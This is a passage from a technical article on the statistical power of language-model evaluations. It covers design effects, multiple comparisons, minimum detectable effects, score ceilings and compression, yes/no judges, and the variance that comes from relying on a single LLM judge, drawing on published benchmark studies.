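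For a comparison between two models, the *design effect* expresses the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Here *m* is the average number of items in a group, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar the per-item differences are within a group. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of items.

Even a weak correlation within groups can greatly increase the number of questions needed when the groups are large. Kotawala examined the ten leading models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the comparison between the fourth and fifth models, the ICC was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5, so the test was equivalent to about 380 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap between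 the two models from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

That correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from many possible subjects. Someone interested in exactly these 14 wouldn't need it, and 14 groups are too few for a precise estimate anyway. The case for a correction is much stronger when the items are variants of one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and keeps them together when it resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. A judged test with several prompts built on one scenario should keep those prompts together in the same way.

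### Many models at once

If ten models were equally good, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This raises the 1.96 in the formula and therefore the required number of items.

For 45 comparisons the multiplier is 3.26 instead of 1.96, and *n* grows by a factor of 2.14. As more comparisons are added, *n* grows slowly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models (666 pairs) on 100 items. Its MDE is 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correction for all 666, so keeping the MDE at 0.28 after correction would take almost three times as many items.

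Testing one model for many possible faults also raises the MDE, because each test needs a lower error rate. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) typically tested 30 to 190 details per model, such as an applicant's gender, to see whether they changed the model's decisions on job, loan and university applications. With 800 pairs of applications and a changed decision in 20% of them, the MDE is 4.4 points at an error rate of 5% and 6.5 points at 0.1%.

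A leaderboard needs a correction for multiple comparisons because readers can compare any two entries, but a firm that only wants to know whether model B beats its current model is making one comparison and needs no correction.

### MDEs on real benchmarks

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated MDEs for MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks on which they tested nine models. For each benchmark they averaged the MDE over pairs of models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results run from 0.007 to 0.092:

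| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDialog | Summarise a patient's exchange with a doctor | Three judges | 0.007 |
| NoteExtract | Put a care plan into a set format | Three judges | 0.009 |
| ACI-Bench | Write a clinical note from a conversation | Three judges | 0.012 |
| MedHallu | Tell factual answers from invented ones | Right or wrong | 0.030 |
| N2C2 | Decide whether a patient qualifies for a trial | Right or wrong | 0.087 |
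| RaceBias | Spot racial bias in an answer | Right or wrong | 0.092 |

The judged benchmarks in this selection have the smallest MDEs, partly because each judged score averages nine ratings (three judges on three criteria). Two models' scores on an item therefore often lie close together, whereas a right-or-wrong score can only be 0 or 1. The MDE also depends on the number of items, which varies between benchmarks.

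But a small MDE does not by itself make a good test, because it is measured in the judge's points rather than in answer quality. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would produce an SD and MDE of zero but detect nothing. An MDE also describes only what a test could detect, so it can't establish that the differences between models are significant, though Bedi and colleagues also use their table to support that claim. Each observed gap still needs its own interval.

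Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons between small models had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, including every comparison with a gap of two points or less. The same was true of 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten, or 6 of 9 after allowing for related questions. In one comparison, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions was statistically significant (p = 0.049), even though the test had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

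### Choosing the difference first

Jarmak recommends setting the MDE at the smallest change that would alter a decision. If the firm would switch models only for an average score gain of at least 0.2, and the SD is 1.0, it needs to score 196 letters. Scoring 784 letters to detect a gain of 0.1 would be wasteful, since the firm would ignore a gain that small.

A threshold chosen in advance also helps the firm interpret a result that is not significant. If it observes a gain of 0.05 on 200 letters, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19, so it can reasonably rule out the gain of 0.2 that would have justified switching. With the same gain on 50 letters, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.33, so the firm cannot rule out a gain of 0.2. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how models interpret one another's stored memories, reports a similarly inconclusive result. One change moved a drift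 measure by 0.009, but with 172 items the MDE was about 0.033. The paper concludes that the data cannot distinguish a small effect from none, and that detecting 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

Tests with low power also exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 items, an SD of 1.0 and a true difference of 0.1, an observed difference must be at least 0.28 to be significant. Every significant result is therefore at least 2.8 times the true difference, or has the wrong sign. Jarmak points out that calculating power afterwards from the observed difference does not help, because the answer largely restates the p-value.

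*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts more often than repeating the same instructions, using 25 judges and four tasks. Of the 87 combinations of judge and task considered reliable enough to interpret, 36 had an estimated effect smaller than the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for that combination. The paper calls these results "uninformative rather than null".

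The flag is useful, but the label is too sweeping. They count a change in agreement of 0.02 as large enough to matter, and three of their combinations, all with estimates below the MDE, support different conclusions:

| Judge and task | Change in agreement | 95% interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, factual accuracy | −0.016 | −0.032 to −0.004 | Rewording has an effect, perhaps a negligible one |
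| Qwen 3.6 Flash, relevance | +0.002 | −0.014 to 0.018 | Any effect is probably too small to matter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, factual accuracy | −0.020 | −0.056 to 0.016 | There may be no effect or a substantial one |

Only the DeepSeek result is uninformative. The MDE is most useful for deciding how many items to collect. After scoring, the interval shows which differences remain plausible.

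## When does score compression reduce statistical power?

The number of items a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference between the models relative to the variation in scores. Compression that shrinks both by the same factor does not change power. It reduces power only when it shrinks the difference by a larger factor than the variation.

### Shifts and uniform shrinkage

Suppose a second judge scores the firm's six letters, and each of its scores equals 4 plus a fifth of the first judge's score. A 2 becomes 4.4 and a 5 stays at 5.0, so all twelve scores lie between 4.4 and 5.0. The average gap between the models and its standard error both fall from 0.33 to 0.07, so the power stays at 17% even though the second judge is more lenient and uses a narrower range.

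The same holds for any constant *c* and any positive factor *k*. If a judge turns every score *x* into *c* + *kx*, the constant cancels out. The difference becomes *k* times as large and so does the standard deviation (SD), so *k* drops out of the sample-size formula:

*n* = (2.80 × *k*SD/(*k* × difference))² = (2.80 × SD/difference)².

The MDE also becomes *k* times as large in the judge's points, but it stands for the same difference in quality as before.

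This works only if *c* and *k* are the same for both models. Even the harshest essay judge Sunkavalli tested could compare two writers fairly if it took the same number of points off both. Severity matters more when a score has to clear a fixed threshold. Sunkavalli notes that a judge's severity can decide which students pass a placement test, and that a new version of a judge can make students seem to have improved or got worse.

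Shifts also distort comparisons when different judges score different models. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, describes this problem in panels where no judge may score models from its own company, so the missing judges differ between models. If one of five judges scores 0.5 points above the panel's average, leaving it out lowers a model's average by 0.125 points, regardless of answer quality. In the English version of the test, the most lenient and most severe judges were 0.95 points apart. *CompanionBench* therefore estimates each judge's severity and removes its effect from the scores before ranking the models.

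### Noise that keeps its size

The second judge in the letters example shrank everything, including any random error in the first judge's scores. A real judge may respond weakly to quality while its errors stay as large as ever. A simple model of this is

score = *a* + *b* × quality + noise.

The constant *a* is the judge's leniency, which doesn't affect the comparison. The slope *b* is the number of points the score rises when quality rises by one unit. Suppose quality has an SD of 1 within each model's answers, the noise has an SD of 0.3, and the true gap between the models is 0.5. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.25, the gap in scores falls to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. The SD of the scores falls proportionally less, from 1.04 to 0.39, because the noise stays the same.

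When each model answers a separate set of items, the number of items needed per model is 2.80² times the sum of the two variances, divided by the squared difference. The table also gives the number for a paired comparison in which the two models' quality correlates at 0.5 across items.

| Slope *b* | Gap in scores | Items per model, separate sets | Items, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 68 | 37 |
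| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 153 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 627 | 596 |

Cutting *b* from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the number of items needed by 2.2 with separate sets and by 3.3 with pairing. Pairing still needs fewer items in every row, but its advantage shrinks because most of the variation at a low slope is noise that the two models don't share.

A judge's random noise can be considerable. When Girrbach and colleagues reran judges ten times with some randomness switched on, even the most consistent judges gave an answer its most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Girrbach and colleagues point out that such inconsistencies matter more when scores cluster in a narrow range. If all the noise in the example were random in this way, averaging four scores per answer would halve the noise's SD and reduce the number of items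 needed from 153 to 85.

The slope can depend on what information the judge has. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate correct and incorrect answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a reference answer, the judges gave averages of 3.91 and 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With one, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap doubled to 3.30. Far more of the correct answers received 5s when judges had the reference answer, but the scores still separated correct from incorrect answers much better.

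### Merged categories

A judge can also lose information by giving the same score to answers of different quality. Suppose the answers of two models deserve these scores:

| Deserved score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
| Model B | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 3.45 |

When each model is tested on separate items, detecting the difference takes about 233 items per model if the judge reports the deserved scores exactly. If the judge gives only 4s and 5s, the number depends on the deserved score at which it switches from 4 to 5.

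| The judge gives a 5 to answers worth | 5s for A | 5s for B | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 95% | 431 |
| 3 or more | 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 4 or more | 40% | 50% | 384 |
| 5 only | 15% | 20% | 902 |

Drawing the line at 3 requires only about a quarter more items than the full scale, although it reduces five categories to two and makes the judge very lenient. The strictest judge in the table requires almost four times as many items as the full scale. The loss of power depends on how many answers from each model fall on either side of the line, so neither leniency nor the number of categories used predicts it very well.

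In the worst case, the line misses the difference altogether. Models C and D differ only in how often they produce a 5 instead of a 4:

| Deserved score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 3% | 10% | 45% | 40% | 4.18 |
| Model D | 2% | 3% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 4.28 |

On the full scale, the comparison takes about 1,246 items per model. If the judge gives its top score to everything worth 4 or more, both models get that score 85% of the time, and their other scores match as well. The expected difference in scores is then zero, so no number of items will reveal that the models differ. If the judge instead gives a 5 only to answers worth a 5, and a 4 to everything else, the comparison takes only 384. It takes fewer than on the full scale because C and D produce poor answers equally often, so telling a 1 from a 3 adds variation to the scores without increasing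 the difference between the models.

Comparisons between strong models are likely to resemble C and D. Both models handle the routine items well, so any difference between them is a difference between good answers. If the top score on the firm's rubric means "correct and complete", a reply that also anticipates the customer's next question gets the same 5 as one that doesn't. The firm would then need harder letters or a rubric that separates good answers from better ones.

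Converting compressed scores to a different scale doesn't restore the lost distinctions between them. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this in a simulation of people taking a test that becomes too easy for them. As the share with perfect marks rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth fell from 369 to 43. Both scaling methods did equally badly, since "no model can separate examinees whose data are identical".

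### Rounding and ties

Rounding also merges categories, and it reduces power most when the scores are already compressed. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores average 4.0 for one model and 4.1 for the other, each with an SD of 0.2. If the judge reports them to several decimal places, 63 items per model are enough to detect the difference. If it rounds to whole numbers, nearly every score becomes a 4, and the comparison needs about 617 items per model. If the averages were instead 4.45 and 4.55, on either side of the boundary between 4 and 5, rounding would raise the number only to 97. Rounding has very little effect on power when the scores spread over several whole numbers.

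Some randomness in the judge can help here. If a judge leans towards 4 but often returns a 5, its average over many answers will be higher than if it rarely returned a 5. If it always returned its most likely score, it would give 4s in both cases and the difference would disappear. This is one reason why Wang and colleagues found that the mean of a judge's probabilities over the possible scores consistently worked better than its single most likely score.

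Tie-prone judges differ in how much power they lose. Of the two described earlier, from the study by Girrbach and colleagues, the Llama model agreed with GPT-4's preference in 50.1% of pairs and disagreed in 7.4%, while InternLM agreed in 16.9% and disagreed in 14.1%. Suppose someone uses each judge to compare two nearly equal models on the same items, counting only which answer gets the higher score, and treats GPT-4's preferences as the truth. The expected difference is proportional to agreements minus disagreements (42.7% and 2.8%), and the variance to the share of pairs without a tie. For the same power, Llama would need about three times as many items as GPT-4, and InternLM about 400 times as many. Ties alone account for a factor of less than two for Llama and about three for InternLM, and wrong choices account for the rest.

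### Yes/no judges

A judge that only passes or fails answers has two categories, and it also puts some answers in the wrong one. The earlier formula for the share of answers it passes rearranges to (1 − specificity) + *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where *θ* is the true share of good answers. The first term is the same for models A and B, so subtracting one share from the other leaves

observed difference = (*θ*<sub>B</sub> − *θ*<sub>A</sub>) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

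Statisticians call the factor on the right *Youden's index*, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often, in which case the verdicts contain no information about which model is better. The derivation assumes the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. If it isn't, the comparison can be biased as well as underpowered.

If the variance of the verdicts stays about the same, the number of items needed grows by a factor of 1/*J*². Suppose 70% of model A's answers and 80% of model B's are good. Detecting this difference with a perfect judge takes 290 items per model. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, *J* is 0.6 and the observed gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The comparison then takes about 813 items per model, which is 2.8 times as many and matches 1/*J*².

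For very lenient judges, 1/*J*² overstates the loss. At the rates used earlier for the judges of programming feedback (96% sensitivity and 25% specificity), *J* is 0.21 and 1/*J*² is almost 23. The judge would pass 89.7% of A's answers and 91.8% of B's. Shares so close to 100% vary less from sample to sample, so detecting the same 10-point gap takes about ten times as many items (2,980), not 23 times as many.

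Values of *J* well below 1 are common. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured *J* for two judges marking two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. *J* ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology. The factor 1/*J*² is 2.2 when *J* is 0.67 and over 100 when *J* is 0.09. The 95% interval for the 0.09 estimate included zero, so that judge may have been no better than chance.

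If *J* is known, dividing the observed difference by it gives an estimate of the true difference. This doesn't restore any power, because the standard error grows by the same factor. Fiedler notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/*J*², and uncertainty about *J* adds to it.

### How large the loss from a ceiling is

Psychologists have long argued over how much ceilings matter. *Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes one such dispute. Schnall reported in 2008 that thinking of cleanliness makes people judge moral wrongs less harshly. When a replication failed to find the effect, Schnall objected that too many people in it had given the highest rating. Another researcher then simulated data with a similar ceiling and an effect as large as the one Schnall had reported. The usual *t*-test, which compares two averages much as the intervals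 here do, still had a power of 70% to 84%.

Šimkovic and Träuble review other work that also found small losses of power. In one simulation, replacing normally distributed values with their ranks reduced power by at most about two percentage points. Adding random error to the ranks raised the loss to ten points, because this noise does not shrink when scores are compressed. Studies of the *t*-test on non-normal data found losses of up to 20 points.

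Larger figures appear in Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, who simulated paired comparisons with a ceiling. When the two sets of true scores had equal spreads and 10% of the first set was at the ceiling, the observed difference was about 15% too small. With 30% at the ceiling, it was about 39% too small. These figures describe the size of the difference, though, and the SD shrinks under a ceiling as well. For normally distributed quality, separate sets of items and a small true gap, the two effects work out as follows:

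| Answers at the ceiling | Difference shrinks by | Extra items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 134% |
| 90% | 90% | 271% |

A ceiling that halves the observed difference therefore increases the number of items needed by only about a third. The loss of power becomes severe when the great majority of answers get the top score. This table is based on the assumptions that the judge still separates answers accurately below the ceiling and that the models differ across the whole range of quality. Models C and D differ only at the top, which violates the second assumption, so the loss of power in comparing them would be much greater.

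A ceiling can also produce false positives. In another set of simulations, Wang and Li gave both sets of scores the same true average but made one set 1.5 times as spread out. The more variable set has more very high values for the ceiling to cut off, so its observed average falls further. With 100 pairs and 30% of the less variable set at the ceiling, the ordinary paired test gave a significant result in 46% of runs instead of 5%. With 500 pairs, it did so in 99%. A model whose quality varies more could lose to a steadier one in this way, even if their average quality is the same.

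Wang and Li recommend a *Tobit model*, which treats a top score as "at least this good" and estimates what the averages would be without the ceiling. In their example with real data, 96 young adults tried twice to recall a list of 12 words, and 33% remembered all 12 the first time and 42% the second. The ordinary test gave a gain of 0.18 words (p = 0.094), and the Tobit model gave 0.38 (p = 0.045). The Tobit model assumes that the hidden values follow a normal distribution. Wang and Li designed their simulated data to meet that assumption, but nobody knows whether the quality of a language model's answers meets it. A Tobit model is still a useful check. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI-written scenarios affect people's views of policy risks, used one to test whether a ceiling had hidden changes in attitude, and found no evidence that it had.

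### Ratings as numbers

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5, but a rubric only puts the scores in order. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) warns that an effect can look substantial under one numbering of the categories and small or absent under another. Suppose one model always earns a 4, while another earns a 3 half the time and a 5 the other half, so their averages are equal. If a 3 means an angry customer and should count as a 1, the first model's average is a full point higher. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing Liddell and Kruschke, notes that collecting more data cannot fix such distortions.

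In many comparisons, the numbers assigned to the score levels can't change which model wins. In the earlier example, model B has a larger share of answers than model A at 2 or more, at 3 or more, at 4 or more and at 5. B therefore has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, though the size of the gap and the power still depend on the numbers. Checking these cumulative shares is quick and shows whether the assumption of equal steps can affect the ranking. Šimkovic and Träuble found that rank-based tests, which avoid this assumption, performed best in their simulations with discrete scores.

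### False interactions

The assumption of equal steps matters much more when someone compares two differences. Suppose the firm adds a prompt instruction that improves every reply by exactly one point, and tries it with a weak model and a strong one.

| | Before | After | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, scores 1 to 4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Strong model, 60% already at 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

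The instruction seems to help the weak model more than twice as much. This is a statistical *interaction* between the instruction and the model, but the ceiling created it, because a reply that already had a 5 could not gain a point. Adding more items makes the false result more statistically significant. A ceiling can also hide a real interaction in which the instruction helps the strong model more. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, attributes the problem to the scale itself, because the difference between two ordered categories has no well-defined size.

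Wang and Li measured how often this kind of error occurs when an analysis relates scores to two other variables. They simulated data with no interaction and imposed a ceiling on the scores and on one of the two variables. With 100 cases and only 10% of that variable's values at the ceiling, the standard analysis falsely detected an interaction in 52% to 70% of runs, depending on how closely the two variables were related.

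The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether language models encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them by comparing scores for treatment and control conversations. One judge gave the control conversations an average score of 0.29, while a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, gave them an average of 1.21. The effect was negative in 1 of 24 comparisons with the first judge and in 8 with the second. The changes were greatest for the Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest.

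A floor alone can reduce an effect to zero, but it shouldn't reverse one if the treatment raises scores throughout the range. *CoMPASS* suggests that the second judge applied a rubric clause too widely, which could explain the reversals. The two judges still ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). *CoMPASS* treats the ranking as its main result and the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

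One way to check for a false interaction is to repeat the analysis where scores have room to move in both directions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether earlier scores influence a judge and found that the judge's scores moved downwards. A ceiling might have explained this, since scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise, but scores still fell by 0.23 points on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34) in the 60 combinations of model and task with baseline averages between 3.0 and 4.5 out of 5.

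## Why can adding items fail to help when one judge does the scoring?

The sample-size formulas so far assume that the judge treats both models alike. But a judge's preference for one model recurs on every item, so adding items does not average it out. This matters more when such preferences are large compared with the real differences between models. Anand measured both, using about 350,000 judgments.

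### Splitting the variance

Anand had nine judges score answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), ranging from 2024 releases to current frontier models. Each judge scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, using one general-purpose rubric. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard (500 difficult prompts from users of the Chatbot Arena website) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions). For a fourth, "screened" set, Anand kept only items on which systems' scores had differed widely in a trial.

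In Anand's model, each score is the sum of an overall average, separate effects of the system, the item and the judge, effects of their combinations, and random noise from run to run. When two systems answer the same items for the same judges, the difficulty of the items and the severity of the judges cancel in the difference between their averages. Four sources of error remain. With *n* items, *K* judges and *R* runs, the error variance of a system's average is

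*σ*<sub>si</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>sj</sub>²/*K* + *σ*<sub>sij</sub>²/(*nK*) + *σ*<sub>e</sub>²/(*nKR*).

The first term covers items that suit one system better than another. The second is the system-by-judge interaction, in which a judge favours or marks down a particular system on all its answers. The third covers a judge's reaction to one system's answer to one item, and the last covers the judge's randomness. Only the system-by-judge term does not contain *n*, so adding items does not reduce it, and it keeps its full size as long as one judge does all the scoring.

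### The limit with one judge

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the systems:

reliability = *σ*<sub>s</sub>²/(*σ*<sub>s</sub>² + error variance).

Here *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is the variance between the systems' true averages. By convention, 0.8 is good enough. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, three of the four error terms vanish and reliability becomes

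*σ*<sub>s</sub>²/(*σ*<sub>s</sub>² + *σ*<sub>sj</sub>²).

When one judge does the scoring, the power to detect a difference between models can reach a limit that adding items won't raise. Similarly, in psychology experiments that use a small sample of stimuli, power levels off below 100%, however many people respond to them.

For MT-Bench with all nine judges, Anand reports 0.044 for *σ*<sub>s</sub>², 0.286 for *σ*<sub>si</sub>² and 0.267 for *σ*<sub>sij</sub>². The other published figures imply about 0.029 for *σ*<sub>sj</sub>² and 0.12 for *σ*<sub>e</sub>². With one run per item, the formulas then give:

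| Judges | Items | Smallest significant difference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Going from 80 items to 1,000 improves reliability only from 0.54 to 0.59. Two judges scoring 30 items do about as well as one judge scoring several hundred.

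Items still matter once there are several judges. With 30 items, Anand reports, MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, because *σ*<sub>si</sub>²/*n* alone accounts for almost all the error that this reliability allows. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, the same variance components require only five judges. Anand advises adding judges before items, but in the paper's own calculations the best design adds both as the number of judge calls grows. For MT-Bench, it is 30 items and four judges with 120 calls, and 108 items and ten judges with 1,080 calls. Repeating a judge's run on the same answer was never the best use of a call.

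### Which judges to include

Three of the nine judges were there to test how much the choice of judge matters. One was deliberately weak, one was an older model of the kind that earlier papers used, and one was a duplicate of another judge, reached through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel. The choice of panel changes the results considerably:

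| Item set | Single-judge limit, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Single-judge limit, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three runs. With the nine-judge panel, one judge falls short of 0.8 on every public set, but with the six current judges, one judge can pass 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, given enough items. Anand says one judge still falls short on MT-Bench, but the limit there is 0.798 with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true limit could be above or below 0.8.

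The six-judge limits may also be too high, because all six judges come from two companies. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. Adding judges from a third company could therefore increase *σ*<sub>sj</sub>² and lower the limits.

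The general-purpose rubric has the opposite effect. Using MT-Bench's own template raised the benchmark's limit, and pairwise comparison nearly removed the problem. The estimates come from a single author's study, and those for Arena-Hard are based on only 17 items. The algebra holds for any set of judges, but the estimates are specific to one rubric and one choice of judges.

### Published improvements against the thresholds

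Anand calculates a "minimum detectable difference" of 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). This formula has no term for power, so it gives the smallest significant difference rather than the MDE. For 80% power the true difference has to be 2.80/1.96, or about 1.4, times as large. For one judge and one run, on the 0 to 5 scale, the thresholds are:

| Item set | Smallest significant difference, 30 items | Smallest significant difference, full set | Difference needed for 80% power, full set |
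|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.54 (80 items) | 0.77 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 (805 items) | 0.59 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.61 (500 items) | 0.87 |
| Screened set | 1.24 | 1.24 (30 items) | 1.77 |

Anand compared these thresholds with headline improvements from published papers, 60 of which were on scales that convert to 0–5. The median improvement was 0.28 points on that scale, and the middle half ranged from 0.13 to 0.63. Seventeen of the 60 were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all seventeen were below MT-Bench's threshold, even with its full 80 questions. That threshold is nearly one point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, so an improvement from 7.2 to 7.4 is about a fifth of the required size.

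The comparison is looser for the other 43 improvements because most came from tests that Anand never measured. Between 60% and 73% of the 60 improvements fall below the public threshold, depending on which threshold applies. Anand treats this range as an upper bound.

There are two reasons to think the thresholds are too high for many of these papers. First, they come from the nine-judge panel. Anand does not publish thresholds for the six current judges, but they can be roughly estimated. If only *σ*<sub>sj</sub>² changed, a limit of 0.798 would imply a *σ*<sub>sj</sub>² of about 0.011 and a threshold of about 0.39 for the full MT-Bench, which is still more than twice the median MT-Bench improvement.

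The second reason is that the formula treats the two systems as independent draws from the whole range of systems. Papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself, and the two versions probably write in much the same style. A judge that favors one is then likely to favor the other, and much of that preference cancels when their scores are compared. Anand found significant differences only 2.5% of the time in the extreme case, where both batches of answers came from the same system. The thresholds therefore suit comparisons between unrelated models better than tests of small changes to one model.

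An improvement below the threshold may still be real, but a single judge's scores are weak evidence for it if a different judge could plausibly have reversed the result.

### Reliability depends on what is scored

Reliability also depends on how much the scored systems differ. Anand repeated the analysis with ten current frontier models. The share of total score variance due to differences between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the screened set. On AlpacaEval 2 it was about 4% in both analyses. Only Arena-Hard still separated the systems fairly well, with a share of 15.7%.

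A smaller spread lowers reliability even if the judge scores as before. On MT-Bench, halving *σ*<sub>s</sub>² from 0.044 to 0.022 while keeping *σ*<sub>sj</sub>² at 0.029 lowers the single-judge limit from 0.60 to 0.43. Close competitors are then ranked almost at random. Among Anand's ten best systems, neighbours differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average. A single judge put two neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges did hardly better.

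Zhu found the same dependence in a different reliability statistic, using the science answers and ten-line checklists described earlier. The *Kuder–Richardson coefficient* (KR-20) measures how consistently a set of yes/no lines ranks the answers. In its standardised form it equals

*qr*/(1 + (*q* − 1)*r*),

where *q* is the number of lines and *r* is the average correlation between them. If some answers are good throughout and others poor throughout, the lines correlate strongly and the coefficient is high. If the answers are all about equally good, it is low, however accurately the judge marks them.

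KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts, which Zhu knew from constructing the answers. Someone who took 0.52 as a measure of the judge would have given a perfect judge the same mediocre rating. The match was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised it again.

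Zhu then simulated answers with different spreads in quality while keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. The coefficient was 0.01 for the narrowest spread and 0.68 for the widest. It was slightly higher for a judge with a 20% error rate and a wide spread of answers (0.457) than for one with a 10% error rate and a narrower spread (0.451).

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) includes Cronbach's alpha, a more general version of KR-20, in an index of how well a judged test's scores fit its rubric. The paper compares judges on the same benchmark, so differences in the spread of the answers don't distort the comparison. Zhu points out that the judge with the higher alpha may still not be more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

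The smallest significant difference avoids some of this problem because *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is not in its formula. Anand prefers it for this reason and because its estimate is far more precise (to within about 7%, while the uncertainty in *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is larger than the estimate itself). But like any threshold in points, it shrinks when scores are compressed. MT-Bench's threshold is lower than Arena-Hard's in points but higher relative to the spread between systems (2.67 standard deviations against 1.57).

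### When a judge's preference counts as error

The analysis so far assumes that the judge is a random draw from a larger group of possible judges. One argument against this assumption is that people choose their judge on purpose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) models the judge as fixed for this reason. If a firm has decided that one judge's scores define the quality it wants, that judge's preferences are part of the definition. The system-by-judge term is then no longer part of the error, and adding items keeps reducing the uncertainty toward zero.

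Few papers limit their claims to one judge's scores. Saying that model B writes better answers than model A implies that another competent judge would agree, but an interval based on one judge does not account for differences between judges. Messing tested such intervals on Chatbot Arena matches, treating the average over three judges and five prompt wordings as the truth. With 100 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording performed reasonably well. With 2,000 matches, they contained the truth only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around a single judge's average. Some of this error came from the prompt wording. Messing's statistical model also has no system-by-judge term, so it cannot show how much changing the judge would affect a comparison between two models.

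Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, provide more direct evidence. They had five current judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena matches that a user had already voted on. For 23 pairs of systems, users preferred one system by at least 60% to 40%. They then resampled up to 100 verdicts per pair to find how many each judge needed to pick the users' favourite in at least 95% of the samples.

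| Judge | Pairs settled with 25 verdicts | Pairs never settled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 16 |

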